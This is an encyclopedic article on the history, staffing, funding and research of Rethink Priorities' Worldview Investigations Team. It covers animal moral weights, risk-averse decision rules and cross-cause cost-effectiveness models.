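# The Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities: origins, mandate and place in the organisation

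## Rethink Priorities and the animal research that came before the team, 2018 to 2022

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a research organisation that advises charitable funders on where their money will do the most good. In January 2023 it set up a Worldview Investigations Team for questions that no single field of charity can settle, such as how much a hen's suffering should count compared with a person's, or what people alive today owe to people who will live centuries from now. This work began before the team existed, in RP's research on animals, and its first audience was people who had already decided to help animals and wanted to know which ones.

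RP belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. They usually sort those ways into cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare or the prevention of global catastrophes. Comparison within one area is relatively easy, because a funder can ask which of two malaria charities saves more lives per dollar. A funder who pays for both bed nets and campaigns against battery cages has no such common unit, yet any division of the money implies an exchange rate between children's lives and hens' comfort. RP's *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* likewise notes that donors who favour some animals over others are often judging their comparative value without saying so. Stating an exchange rate explicitly lets people debate it, though it may still be wrong.

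Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) and Marcus A. Davis founded RP in January 2018 as a project of Rethink Charity, an EA group that Hurford had co-founded. They came from global health, where they had helped to start an organisation that texted vaccination reminders to new parents in India. *Five Years of Rethink Priorities* says they had wanted to apply the methods of global health to neglected fields such as animal welfare. In *Announcing Rethink Priorities*, they committed to a six-month trial and promised to shut the project down if they saw no impact within a year. Davis worked on it full time, while Hurford kept a job in data science and worked on it in his spare time.

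The trial quickly became an organisation. By December 2018 Rethink Priorities (RP) had a team of ten and a budget of $447,000 for the coming year (Rethink Priorities 2018). A year later it reported spending 80% of its time on farmed and wild animals. In a 2020 conference session, *Q&A with Marcus Davis*, Davis explained that few people were researching animal welfare, so a newcomer could hope for good returns. The share of time spent on animals fell as RP hired for other fields. In November 2021 RP had 28 staff and spent 61% of its time on animals (Rethink Priorities 2021). By late 2022, after hiring 32 people in a year, it had 58 permanent staff, or 55 full-time equivalents (Rethink Priorities 2022). It then spent 36% of its research time on animals, the same share as on longtermism, the EA name for work meant to benefit the distant future.

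### Which animals can feel

Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations Team*, the post that introduced the team in 2023, traces its history back to some of RP's earliest research, on whether invertebrates are sentient (able to feel anything). The question mattered because, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, more than 99.9% of animals are invertebrates, yet animal activists within EA devoted less than 1% of their spending to them. That division is fine if insects and crustaceans feel nothing, but very unlikely to be the best one if they do feel.

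Nobody can observe a crab's pain directly, so the researchers listed features that might indicate consciousness. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each one in different groups of animals and set out the results in a database, Rethink Priorities' *Invertebrate Sentience Table*. The research group Faunalytics, which summarised the work for animal advocates in *Invertebrate Sentience*, counted 50 categories of behaviour and biology and 13 of invertebrates.

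RP found some evidence of sentience in large groups of invertebrates, especially cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans), though a tally of features cannot prove that an animal is conscious. It argued that these animals' share of the money should rise, partly to pay for better research. Davis had known little about the subject beforehand and came to think it plausible that a wide range of these species can feel. He put the chance that a snail can feel at something like 5%, and thought even those odds made it irresponsible to boil animals alive.

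When RP surveyed about 100 relevant people in 2019, 13 said its invertebrate research had changed their beliefs, the second-highest figure for any of its projects. Six said they had done something differently, and only one of them mentioned a donation.

### How much an animal has at stake

Sentient animals may differ in how much can go well or badly for them. Jason Schukraft, a philosopher on RP's staff, examined these differences in five reports in 2020. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* (Schukraft, 2020) begins by separating two ideas that people tend to conflate. An animal's capacity for welfare is how good or bad its life can be, and its moral status is how much a given amount of its welfare matters. Unitarians such as Peter Singer hold that equal amounts of welfare count equally in all animals, while hierarchists such as Shelly Kagan hold that the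 same amount counts for more in a being of higher status. A unitarian can still think that a pig has more welfare to gain or lose than a silkworm, provided that the pig can feel both better and worse than the silkworm can.

Schukraft tied an animal's capacity for welfare to the normal variation among typical members of its species. This excluded limits set by circumstance, such as a sow's lifelong confinement in a crate, and gains that would require genetic engineering, such as making a sow far happier than any real pig. The later reports compared ways of measuring this capacity. Two of them dealt with the possibility that some animals experience more in a second than others, and with a possible measure of this, the critical flicker-fusion frequency, which is the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady.

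Schukraft's main aim was to improve how money is divided within animal advocacy, and the secondary aim was to improve how it is divided between animals and people. Schukraft thought the ideal division would be useful to know even for advocates who could not yet put it into practice. For example, practical obstacles might limit farmed insects to 1/300 of the movement's resources. Removing those obstacles would be very valuable if insects deserve a third of the resources, but hardly worth the trouble if they deserve 1/299.

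### The Moral Weight Project

In May 2021 RP began to quantify this framework through the Moral Weight Project, led by Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University who joined RP that year. A team of 12 academic contractors reviewed the evidence for 95 traits in 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms.

A moral weight is the factor that converts a benefit to a member of one species into a benefit to a member of another. Some people in EA had estimated it by asking how much they, or the public, cared about chickens. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* rejects that approach, because the question is how much people ought to care, and replaces it with four assumptions:

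- Utilitarianism: one ought to maximise expected welfare.
- Hedonism: welfare consists wholly of experiences that feel good or bad.
- Valence symmetry: good and bad experiences of equal intensity affect welfare equally.
- Unitarianism: equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

On these assumptions, the welfare range is what matters. This is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can experience at a given time, usually stated relative to the human range. RP compared welfare to water and animals to buckets of different sizes, where a litre counts the same in any bucket but larger buckets hold more.

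No instrument measures the intensity of pleasure or pain, so the project started from theories of what these feelings are for. They may signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare options on a common scale, or help it learn. If so, traits linked to complex representation, complex decisions or a rich emotional life bear on how wide an animal's range of intensity is. One such trait is reversal learning, the ability to stop a behaviour that no longer brings a reward and switch to another. Reviewers judged whether each species probably had each trait, probably lacked it, or could not be classified because there was too little evidence. The team fed these judgments into several models and ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw random values for uncertain inputs and record the spread of results. It then adjusted the figures for differences in the speed of experience and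 for the probability that the species is sentient.

Rethink Priorities arrived at the following estimates, in which 1 stands for the human range.

| Species | Median | Interval from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
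| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

People repeat the medians more readily than the intervals, which is unfortunate because the upper figure for chickens is more than four hundred times the lower one. RP described the estimates as placeholders, but also as the best available. It also denied that they make one person worth three chickens, because they compare the intensity of experience at a moment and leave out how long each animal lives.

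### From a welfare range to a cost-effectiveness estimate

For example, if an animal's welfare range were one third of a human's, and a reform improved its life by half of its own range for a year, a funder would count the gain as half of a third, or one sixth, of the human range for a year.

Health funders measure benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and averting one DALY means saving one year of healthy human life. Converting the sixth into DALYs requires a further assumption about where zero welfare lies in the human range. If human welfare runs from zero up to full health, the whole range for a year equals one DALY, and the reform averts the equivalent of a sixth of a DALY per animal. If welfare can fall as far below zero as it can rise above it, one DALY covers only the upper half of the range, and the reform averts the equivalent of a third of a DALY per animal. If the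 reform reaches 600 animals for $1,000, averting a DALY costs $10 under the first assumption and $5 under the second. RP's example of moving hens from cages to aviaries came to 0.0125 DALYs per hen per year in the project's introduction and 0.025 in the later post with the estimates, because only the later post assumed that human welfare can fall below zero.

The calculation also requires an estimate of where the animal stands on its own scale before and after the reform, which the Moral Weight Project left to others. It depends on philosophical assumptions too, some of which matter less than one might expect. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare on almost any theory, so giving up hedonism would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. RP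 later estimated that doing so would probably reduce the animals' figures by about two thirds. Some critics want lower numbers, but Višak (2022) argues that all species have the same capacity for welfare whatever their cognitive abilities, which would make most of the medians in the table far too low.

The main objection is that the traits may not show how intensely an animal feels. Skill at reversal learning, for example, may not correspond to intensity of feeling, and nobody has an independent measure of intensity to test the list against. RP shared some of this scepticism, but replied that every trait on the list is relevant on at least one version of hedonism or one theory of what feelings are for, and that a long list is safer than a short one as long as nobody can say which theory is right. This is a reasonable way to choose traits under that uncertainty, but covering more theories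 doesn't make any of them more likely to be true.

RP found it harder to answer a related objection, that scientists seldom publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait. The literature therefore probably overstates which traits animals have. RP called this a good objection and did not know how large a discount it warranted, though its models already counted missing data against the animals. It also kept some odd results, such as a wider welfare range for bees than for salmon, which its own researchers found implausible but had no principled way to change.

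### Why Open Philanthropy paid for it

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was the funder with the most obvious use for such numbers, and by 2022 it was Rethink Priorities' main client. It practised worldview diversification, in which a funder unsure which worldview is right divides its budget among several plausible ones and looks for the best grants within each. A worldview in this sense is a set of moral and empirical commitments, with an attitude to risk, that together imply how to spend money. Rethink Priorities named the usual three: longtermist, concerned with people in the near term, and concerned with both people and animals in the near term.

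With separate budgets, a funder does not have to weigh chickens' welfare against people's for every grant, but it still has to do so when deciding how large each budget should be. If a chicken's welfare range is anywhere near a third of a human's, anyone who takes animals seriously will see an enormous amount at stake on farms. If it is close to zero, the two near-term worldviews recommend much the same grants and hardly need separate budgets.

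Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research* (2021) records two grants to RP in March 2021, totalling $315,500 over two years. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of the money behind Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Open Philanthropy hoped the research would help it compare opportunities within farm animal welfare, set priorities across causes, and update the assumptions behind its worldview diversification. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the two staff members who investigated the grants, had already studied the subject. The EA Forum's *Moral weight* entry lists Muehlhauser's 2017 report for Open Philanthropy on consciousness and moral patienthood, the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy added $15,000 to buy open-access rights for a book on the project, which Oxford University Press published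 as *Weighing Animal Welfare*.

Open Philanthropy filed all of these grants under farm animal welfare, regardless of their relevance to its other budgets. Rethink Priorities (RP) likewise ran the Moral Weight Project from its Animal Welfare department because it had no worldview team. The idea of such a team appeared in plans RP published in November 2021, which included a possible department to study the implications of different views about the value of animals or of people in the far future. RP placed the department in the most ambitious of three budgets, under a temporary heading, and was unsure it could carry out that budget.

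## The launch in 2023: mandate, staff and place in the organisation

In November 2022, Rethink Priorities (RP) published its plan for 2023 and included a worldview team in all three of its budgets. Under the plan, the team would start with about one full-time equivalent (FTE) even if the rest of the organisation did not grow. RP named the Moral Weight Project as an example of the team's work already under way.

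RP estimated how much money it still had to find under three rates of growth:

| Scenario | Team's staff in 2023 | Team's funding gap to the end of 2023 | RP's total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | about 1 FTE | $0.34 million | $12.7 million |
| Moderate growth | about 1.75 FTE | $0.95 million | $20.0 million |
| High growth | about 2.75 FTE | $2.0 million | $28.5 million |

These sums exceed a year's costs because RP wanted every area to finish 2023 with 18 months of reserves and did not count grants it expected to receive. The team still made up a small share of the funding RP sought, about one-fourteenth under the high-growth scenario, in which it would expand to eight or ten FTE in 2024 with the help of contractors.

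RP was looking for money just after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had closed. RP had built another team largely to find projects for the Future Fund to support, and that team now needed new backers and perhaps a new purpose. RP had enough in reserve to survive, but expected to delay some of its most promising new projects. It also resolved to rely less on any single funder, which could withdraw and leave a gap in its budget, or stay but ignore its research and leave RP with little influence.

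### The mandate

Rethink Priorities launched the team in January 2023 under Fischer. When it introduced the team publicly some weeks later, it said the purpose was to improve how the effective altruism (EA) movement allocates its resources. By July 2024, *AMA* (Fischer, Clatterbuck et al. 2024) had widened this to allocation "within and beyond" the movement.

The team's method was to replace large philosophical questions with narrower ones that researchers could model. Few people expect funders to agree soon on what matters, so the team proposed to ask, for example, whether there are real cases in which empowering people conflicts with improving their welfare, and whether any plausible valuation of the two would favour empowerment. Other questions concerned how to convert between units. Health charities count the DALYs they avert, while people who work on existential risk (the risk of human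 extinction or a comparable catastrophe) may measure the risk they remove in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Like RP as a whole, the team both took commissions from organisations in the movement and ran its own projects. It chose its own projects for their expected effect on how funders divide money. RP's example of a commission was a series of short studies of worldview diversification. It identified the client only as a major funder that wanted to think better about allocation across cause areas.

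One of the questions RP listed for the team concerned how to divide worldviews. RP argued that the usual list of three needed at least one more, because funders should split the longtermist worldview, like the near-term one, by whether it counts animals. If a funder gives every worldview an equal budget, longtermist work gets a third of the money with three worldviews and half with four, even though the funder has learned nothing new about the future. Real funders need not divide their money this way, but a model can show them how much their allocation depends on how they divide the worldviews.

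In both modes the team was to work backward from the choices funders face rather than from first principles. So it would often try to improve the tools funders already used, since they might never adopt a better one. Where neither argument nor evidence could settle a question, the team would offer a sensitivity analysis, which shows how a decision changes with the answer one assumes. If the same grant comes out best on every plausible answer, the funder can make it without settling the question. A team that works backward may overlook options that no funder is considering, but the second mode gave the team some room to look for those.

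RP planned for the team to write mainly for the EA Forum, speak at EA events and brief funders directly. The team would publish in academic journals only as a means to better decisions, because people in EA draw on academic work and policymakers take it seriously.

RP set up the team to do mostly research whose effect on decisions is difficult to establish. Davis warned in 2020 that work on big considerations, such as moral weight, is much harder to connect to changed behaviour than a proposal for a new charity or advice on a pending grant. Such a project might redirect a great deal of money or change nobody's mind, and RP might not know which even after finishing it.

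### The first staff and their three promises

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities introduced six members. Three were philosophers:

- Bob Fischer, the team's leader.
- Hayley Clatterbuck of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who had published on probability, evolutionary biology and animal minds.
- Derek Shiller, who had written on consciousness and metaethics and had been lead web developer for The Humane League, an animal charity.

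The other three brought quantitative training:

- Arvo Muñoz Morán, who had studied mathematics, philosophy and economics and also worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.
- David Bernard, who was finishing a doctorate at the Paris School of Economics on forecasting and causal inference.
- Laura Duffy, a statistics graduate who also coordinated research for Davis.

RP had also hired two programmers, Chase Carter and Agustín Covarrubias, to speed up the release of a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, the first of three promised outputs. The model let users compare, for instance, campaigns for farmed animals with work on AI safety, or malaria prevention with attempts to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

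The second promise was to survey people who had thought hard about the model's inputs. The inputs included how much a project can reduce existential risk, how much gains in human welfare matter relative to gains in animal welfare, and what it costs to save a life in a poor country.

The third was a series of reports on the model's cruxes, the points on which its conclusions depend. RP named three: the moral weights of animals, the expected value of the future, and the choice between making a difference and doing good in expectation. The last choice matters when, for example, one project will certainly save five lives and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million. The second project saves ten lives in expectation, twice as many as the first, but it will almost certainly save nobody, so a donor who wants to make a difference may reasonably choose the first.

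The team released the model in November 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Publications* lists it as the ninth post in the sequence *Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation* (CURVE). In its review of the year, Rethink Priorities (2023) reported that the team had completed the sequence after finishing the initial work on moral weights, and counted research on risk aversion among its highlights. The sequence and related work also covered the value of the long-term future, so the team had addressed all three cruxes within months of promising to.

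The surveys seem not to have appeared that year. RP did not mention them in the summary of its annual review. In an appeal to donors that November, Rethink Priorities (2023) was still seeking money to interview users of the model, a smaller exercise with a different purpose. The surveys would have been useful because several of the model's inputs are matters of judgment. For example, nobody can measure how much a grant reduces the chance of extinction, but a survey could at least have shown how widely informed people disagree about it.

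### A department beside the causes it compared

The team was a department of RP, alongside departments for particular causes. RP expected to spend about $11.4 million in 2023, excluding the independent projects it hosted, and divided its resources as follows. The dollar amounts are approximate and calculated from the percentages.

| Area | Share of resources | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 29% | $3.3 million |
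| Artificial intelligence | 23% | $2.6 million |
| Global health and development | 16% | $1.8 million |
| Worldview investigations | 11% | $1.3 million |
| Existential security | 10% | $1.1 million |
| Surveys and data analysis | 9% | $1.0 million |

In December 2023 Davis gave a lower figure for the team, about $900,000 for the year. Part of the difference may come from RP's practice of spreading the cost of its operations staff across departments, but RP did not reconcile the two figures. On either figure, the team had outgrown its plan. RP had about 47 FTE of researchers and divided its staff time in roughly the same proportions as its money, which implies about five FTE for worldview research, compared with the 2.75 allowed for in the high-growth scenario.

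Davis and Wildeford ran RP together as co-chief executives. Wildeford (2023) said in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session that July, that Davis was responsible for animal welfare, global health and worldview investigations, and Wildeford for AI governance, existential security and surveys. The team therefore reported to the same executive as the animal department that had run the Moral Weight Project. In April 2024, RP's *Our Team* still listed Worldview Investigations as a department, with Fischer, Clatterbuck, Shiller and Muñoz Morán, but no longer included Duffy or Bernard.

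Wildeford hoped the new team would help RP decide how to allocate its own work. He explained that RP worked on several causes partly because it found building good teams in each of them easier than deciding which cause deserved priority, and he admitted to feeling "a lot of cluelessness" about comparisons between causes. The team was in an awkward position because a firm conclusion about which causes deserve more money would also apply to RP's other departments and the grants that paid their staff.

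### Independence from Open Philanthropy

Among Rethink Priorities' funders, Open Philanthropy, which RP named as its largest, had the most at stake in such conclusions. In a discussion below the November 2023 appeal, RP disclosed that its largest client, presumably Open Philanthropy, had supplied about 47% of its income that year. RP expected the share to be between 40% and 60% in 2024.

The team itself depended on Open Philanthropy much less. According to Davis, Open Philanthropy covered about $210,000 of the team's $900,000. Of this, $152,000 paid for private projects on Open Philanthropy's own priorities, and $58,000 went towards the cross-cause model. Davis did not say whether the private projects included the studies of worldview diversification. Open Philanthropy paid for about 8% of the team's public work and was the only institution to fund any of it. Individual donors and RP's unrestricted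 funds covered the rest. RP's statement that individuals covered more than 90% of its worldview and survey work fits the team only if one excludes the private projects.

In 2022 about a third of RP's projects were commissions, mostly for Open Philanthropy, and RP considered that share acceptable while it looked for other clients. Wildeford argued that letting donors' funding guide its work gave RP an independent check on its own priorities and kept it responsive to the people it served. Much of the money was also restricted to a particular cause, so turning it down would not have freed it for a better one. But Wildeford thought donors' priorities were unlikely to be the best ones for RP, and worried that they would influence its work more than he wanted.

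When asked in the discussion whether its researchers were independent, Rethink Priorities (RP) replied that no contract let a client veto what it published, except for confidential information. It said it knew of no case in which an institutional client had opposed publishing something RP wanted to publish, and that it had often refused work for clients who only wanted their existing beliefs confirmed. It expected to survive in some form if it lost its largest client.

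A former researcher on wild animal welfare described a way other than a veto that a funder can influence research. Open Philanthropy had asked for his opinion of a grant in that field. He recommended the grant, but added that the field was not very promising and that EA should not fund many researchers in it. He wrote that when RP later asked him to resign, it gave this remark as one of the reasons, because Open Philanthropy was a main funder of RP's work on wild animals. He later clarified that it was not the main reason and that he had already said he would leave in three months. Davis replied that the incident was not a reason for the resignation. A former member of the global health team reported never feeling pushed towards a particular answer.

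Davis did confirm the policy behind the dispute. RP's management expected to know roughly what researchers would say before they sent a funder anything implying that it should seriously reduce or stop supporting a department. The former researcher objected that praise for a department required no such notice, so funders would hear too little criticism. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, who sometimes advises on grants, called the policy "a very substantial tax on sharing information with funders". RP answered that an organisation of about 70 people needs rules that would not make sense in an organisation of seven.

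RP's concern about surprises is understandable, but the objection is a good one, especially for research on priorities. The former researcher asked whether someone who concluded that AI safety mattered more than every other cause could freely tell funders so. He had not read the worldview team's work and did not accuse it of bias. Still, the policy might discourage the team's members from drawing the most useful kind of conclusion, that a funder should move money out of a field in which RP employs people. If RP had published the rule, as one commenter suggested, funders would at least have known how to interpret what its staff told them.

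Davis also said that funders had no say in the team's findings, and that as far as he knew Open Philanthropy had not adopted the approach recommended in RP's major work on moral weights or in the CURVE sequence. This is some evidence of independence, since researchers trying to please their funder would probably have recommended something closer to what it already did. But it is also close to the danger RP had described in 2022, that a funder would keep paying for research without changing its decisions.

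RP responded by seeking more donors. For the period to the end of 2024, it aimed to raise between $500,000 and $1.4 million from sources other than Open Philanthropy, depending on how fast it grew. In its November appeal, RP sought at least $110,000 of such support from people giving less than $100,000 each. It argued that large funders often wait until an idea has matured, so smaller donors have to pay for the early attempts, including those that fail. When a potential donor asked what RP would do with the first $250,000 of unrestricted money, a member of its leadership provisionally assigned $100,000 to research on priorities among causes, more than to any other item.

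Open Philanthropy continued to fund RP in 2023, recommending two grants totalling $670,000 for general support and research on global health and wellbeing. It expected the research to inform its choice of causes within that field. In January 2024 it recommended a further $2.1 million, and Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* (2024) lists Worldview Investigations among the programmes the grant would support.

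## New models, lost funding and a change of leadership, 2023 to 2025

From the autumn of 2023, the team worked mainly on how to make decisions under uncertainty, with animals as one case among several. The Moral Weight Project had given funders a rate for converting a hen's welfare into a person's, but funders who accepted the rate still had to decide how to act on such uncertain figures. A shrimp, for example, may feel a good deal or nothing at all. Funders face a similar problem with a grant meant to prevent human extinction, which will probably change nothing but might save everyone.

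The team published the CURVE sequence in October and November 2023. The opening post, *Causes and uncertainty*, cast doubt on two common views about how to set priorities. One is that donors should maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the option with the highest total. The other is that donors who do this will put existential risk ahead of every other cause. The team did not propose its own division of money.

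### Ways of being cautious

Suppose a donor can either produce 100 units of welfare for certain or take a 1% chance of producing 50,000. The gamble has an expected value of 500 units, five times the sure thing's. A cautious donor might square the probability before multiplying. One percent squared is 0.01%, so the gamble is now worth only 5 units, while the sure thing is still worth 100.

Clatterbuck used this squaring rule, which the philosopher Lara Buchak offers as a working example, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*. Its effect depends on what the donor is cautious about. The donor above wants to avoid a gift that achieves nothing, an attitude the team called difference-making risk aversion. Another donor may care more about avoiding the worst states of the world. Suppose the 1% is the chance that 50,000 units of suffering already exist, and that the gift would end them.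 This donor squares the probability of the better outcome, which lowers the 99% chance of no such suffering to about 98%. The suffering now gets almost 2% of the weight instead of 1%, so ending it is worth 995 units to this donor, compared with 5 to the first, even though they agree on all the facts.

Clatterbuck tested both attitudes on a choice between helping 100 million farmed shrimp slightly and helping 1,000 people a great deal, assuming a 10% chance that shrimp are sentient. On these invented numbers, helping the shrimp has an expected value of 100,000 units and helping the people has one of 40,000. Caution about the worst outcome raises the shrimp figure from 100,000 to 190,000, caution about making no difference lowers it from 100,000 to 10,000, and neither changes the figure for people. Helping chickens, which are numerous and very probably sentient, came out ahead of helping shrimp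 or people under all three rules.

Donors may also distrust the probabilities themselves. Someone who has watched a coin land a thousand times and someone who knows nothing about it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the first has much reason to rely on that figure. A donor who dislikes relying on guesses will prefer to help people rather than shrimp, or will pay for research on whether shrimp can feel.

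Philosophers have criticised difference-making risk aversion in particular. Greaves and colleagues argued in 2022 that donors with this aversion care about being the cause of good things, when they should care only that good things happen. Clatterbuck replied that one can want more of the possible futures to turn out better than they otherwise would, whoever gets the credit. That reply is fair, but Clatterbuck also raised a harder problem: whether a grant looks worthwhile depends on how donors group their grants. If a donor helps five species, each with an independent 10% chance of being sentient, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them is. Grants that look futile one at a time may then look reasonable together. This is awkward for a large funder, because reviewing its grants in batches could change the recommendation.

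In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy applied a wider set of rules to more realistic projects. Duffy used Buchak's rule, a difference-making version of it, a rule that gives harmful outcomes more weight the worse they are, and rules that penalise uncertain probabilities. The table shows some of the results as powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column, because the units differ between rules.

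| Project | Expected value | Moderate aversion to making no difference | Moderate aversion to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project, effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer existential risk project, same duration | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| Risky existential risk project, effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 |
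| Reducing ammonia on shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even mild caution produces the negative scores. Someone who maximises expected value will choose any chance above 1% of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain. Duffy found that donors who would require at least a 3% chance should reject every existential risk project in the study if they count only catastrophes actually prevented.

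Cage-free campaigns did well under nearly every rule and usually averted more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as the malaria charity. But this result depends on the Moral Weight Project. Duffy expected that if the welfare range for hens were only 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns would still lead, but by well under a factor of ten. Duffy also acknowledged that many of the other inputs were guesses.

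Other posts in the sequence questioned the case for existential risk work. The team found that this work's value is astronomical only under a few assumptions about how long humanity will last and how the risks will change. It also considered contractualism, the view that morality concerns what people can justify to each person their actions affect. It argued that, on this view, the surest global health projects take priority over existential risk work and probably over most work on animals.

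*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the full series on the EA Forum, still comes down on the side of maximising expected value, but with less certainty that this clearly favours reducing existential risk. That seems about right. The series gives donors good reason to do the calculation rather than assume the answer, but it does not show that they should be averse to risk, or how averse.

### The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model

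The model released with CURVE compares projects in different cause areas by expressing every result as the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000. For each uncertain input, such as the number of hens a campaign will reach, the user specifies a range of values and how likely different parts of it are. The program then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as in the Moral Weight Project, with 150,000 sets of draws.

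It also randomly determines, in each set, whether the project succeeds. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, about 30% of the results are zero. A simpler model would reduce every result by 30%, which gives the same average but hides the chance of achieving nothing. Including the zeros lets users compare the full spread of results for two projects, which they need to do if they are risk-averse.

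With inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible, the best animal projects had much higher expected value than the leading global health projects, with somewhat more uncertainty. Existential risk projects had the highest expected value over the long run, but 150,000 draws were far too few to estimate it. The estimate switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only after billions of draws.

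This is because nearly all the value comes from rare cases in which a project prevents extinction and humanity goes on to settle other star systems. If one draw in ten million produced such a case, for example, more than 98% of runs would include none. The average therefore depends mostly on how long our descendants will survive and how fast they will spread through space, neither of which anyone knows. By default the model stops counting after a thousand years, though users can extend the period.

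RP called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons. It leaves out whole types of work, including promoting vegetarianism and improving how institutions make decisions. It also draws each input independently, although some inputs are probably correlated. If risk-reduction projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands quickly, their expected value could become hugely negative. The model is more useful for identifying which disagreements matter. In the long-run calculations, for instance, the value of an individual life hardly affected the result, so two donors who disagree about it could move on to other questions.

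### CRAFT: dividing a budget

Donors need more than a ranking of projects to decide how to divide a budget. Duffy's estimates applied only to small sums because they ignored diminishing returns, where each further dollar does less good as the best opportunities become fully funded. In July 2024 the team released two tools for building whole portfolios, along with a series of posts called the Charitable Resource Allocation Frameworks and Tools (CRAFT) sequence.

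Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations* presents the first, the Portfolio Builder, as a way to see how a donor's empirical assumptions and attitude to risk affect what the donor should fund. Users choose a decision theory and specify how quickly returns diminish in each area. If returns diminish quickly, even a donor with no aversion to risk will split the money between areas, because the second million in the best area may do less good than the first million in the next best.

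The Moral Parliament Tool is for donors who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the donor's confidence in it, and the donor chooses how the parliament makes decisions. In an example from the sequence, a hungry village wants to clear a forest for grazing, which would starve an endangered species of monkey. The village should keep the forest under a theory that guarantees every individual a minimum of welfare, but should clear it under one that maximises total welfare or one that puts people first.

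Suppose the donor gives these theories 40%, 35% and 25% of the seats. A simple majority vote clears the forest. Dividing the land in proportion to seats saves 40% of it. The donor might also weight each theory's seats by how much is at stake under that theory. The whole forest may then survive if starving the monkeys is a far graver wrong under the first theory than clearing too little land is under the others. The donor's moral beliefs are the same in all three cases, so the different outcomes come from the voting procedure.

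A commenter complained that nature has no value for its own sake in any of the three theories. The team replied that it had built the tool around the main values of the EA community, which is mostly utilitarian, and that the tool could still help people think about moral uncertainty. But the tool's recommendations won't reflect a user's values if the parliament doesn't include them.

### The question session of August 2024

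On August 7 and 8, 2024, the team answered questions about its work on the EA Forum, and several members described how that work had changed their minds. One was struck by how little risk aversion was needed to move most of a portfolio to animals, and sometimes to global health, even on assumptions fairly favourable to existential risk work. Another no longer thought preventing extinction was the best way to help the distant future. In the Cross-Cause Model, a small improvement in the future's direction was worth a great deal, so this member now favoured AI policy work outside safety. A member who had come to EA through Peter Singer's arguments about animals and poverty had become more willing to see money go to causes that did not appeal to them personally.

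These changes show that the models' results could surprise the people who built them, but they are weaker evidence of influence than a change in someone else's budget would be. When asked what people in EA get wrong about priorities, Fischer named overconfidence and said that too many assume they know how the numbers will come out without running them.

One commenter thought the team's own numbers were overconfident, because precise probabilities hide how little anyone knows. The commenter cited the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who argues that no convincing decision theory supports EA's usual priorities once we give weight to the long term and accept how deeply uncertain we are. Suppose a grant will either lower the risk of extinction or raise it by the same amount, and the evidence fits any probability of success from 40% to 60%. The grant would be worth making at 60% but harmful at 40%.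 A model that samples from this range will average the results into a single expected value, as if the user knew how likely each probability was.

Fischer, Clatterbuck and colleagues admitted that they had no compelling account of where Mogensen's argument goes wrong. They thought a solution that avoids its most radical implications probably exists, and saw no need to suspend work on priorities until somebody finds it. They defended the model's use of distributions as reasonable for practical purposes, since the alternative might be not to calculate expected values at all.

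This is a sensible way to carry on, but it does not answer the objection, which remains serious for the long-run results. The objection applies less to the estimates for hens and malaria nets, at least if one ignores their distant effects. But the commenter's conclusion that donors should fund projects at random does not follow, because having no reason to prefer one project is not a reason to choose by lottery.

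Another participant asked how far Open Philanthropy relied on the team's advice, given that it was tightening its criteria for animal grants while CURVE had found animal work to be a strong option. The team said that several people there had reviewed its work favourably and discussed risk aversion with it, but that it could not comment on Open Philanthropy's internal decisions. When someone else asked about impact, the team pointed to economists who study animal welfare and said it could share more in private. Davis had said the year before that, as far as he knew, Open Philanthropy had not adopted the team's approach, and outsiders could not tell whether that had changed.

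### Funding from January 2024 to the end of 2025

In January 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.1 million for five of RP's research programmes and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that RP had incubated. Open Philanthropy did not specify the team's share. Splitting the money equally six ways would have given the team $350,000.

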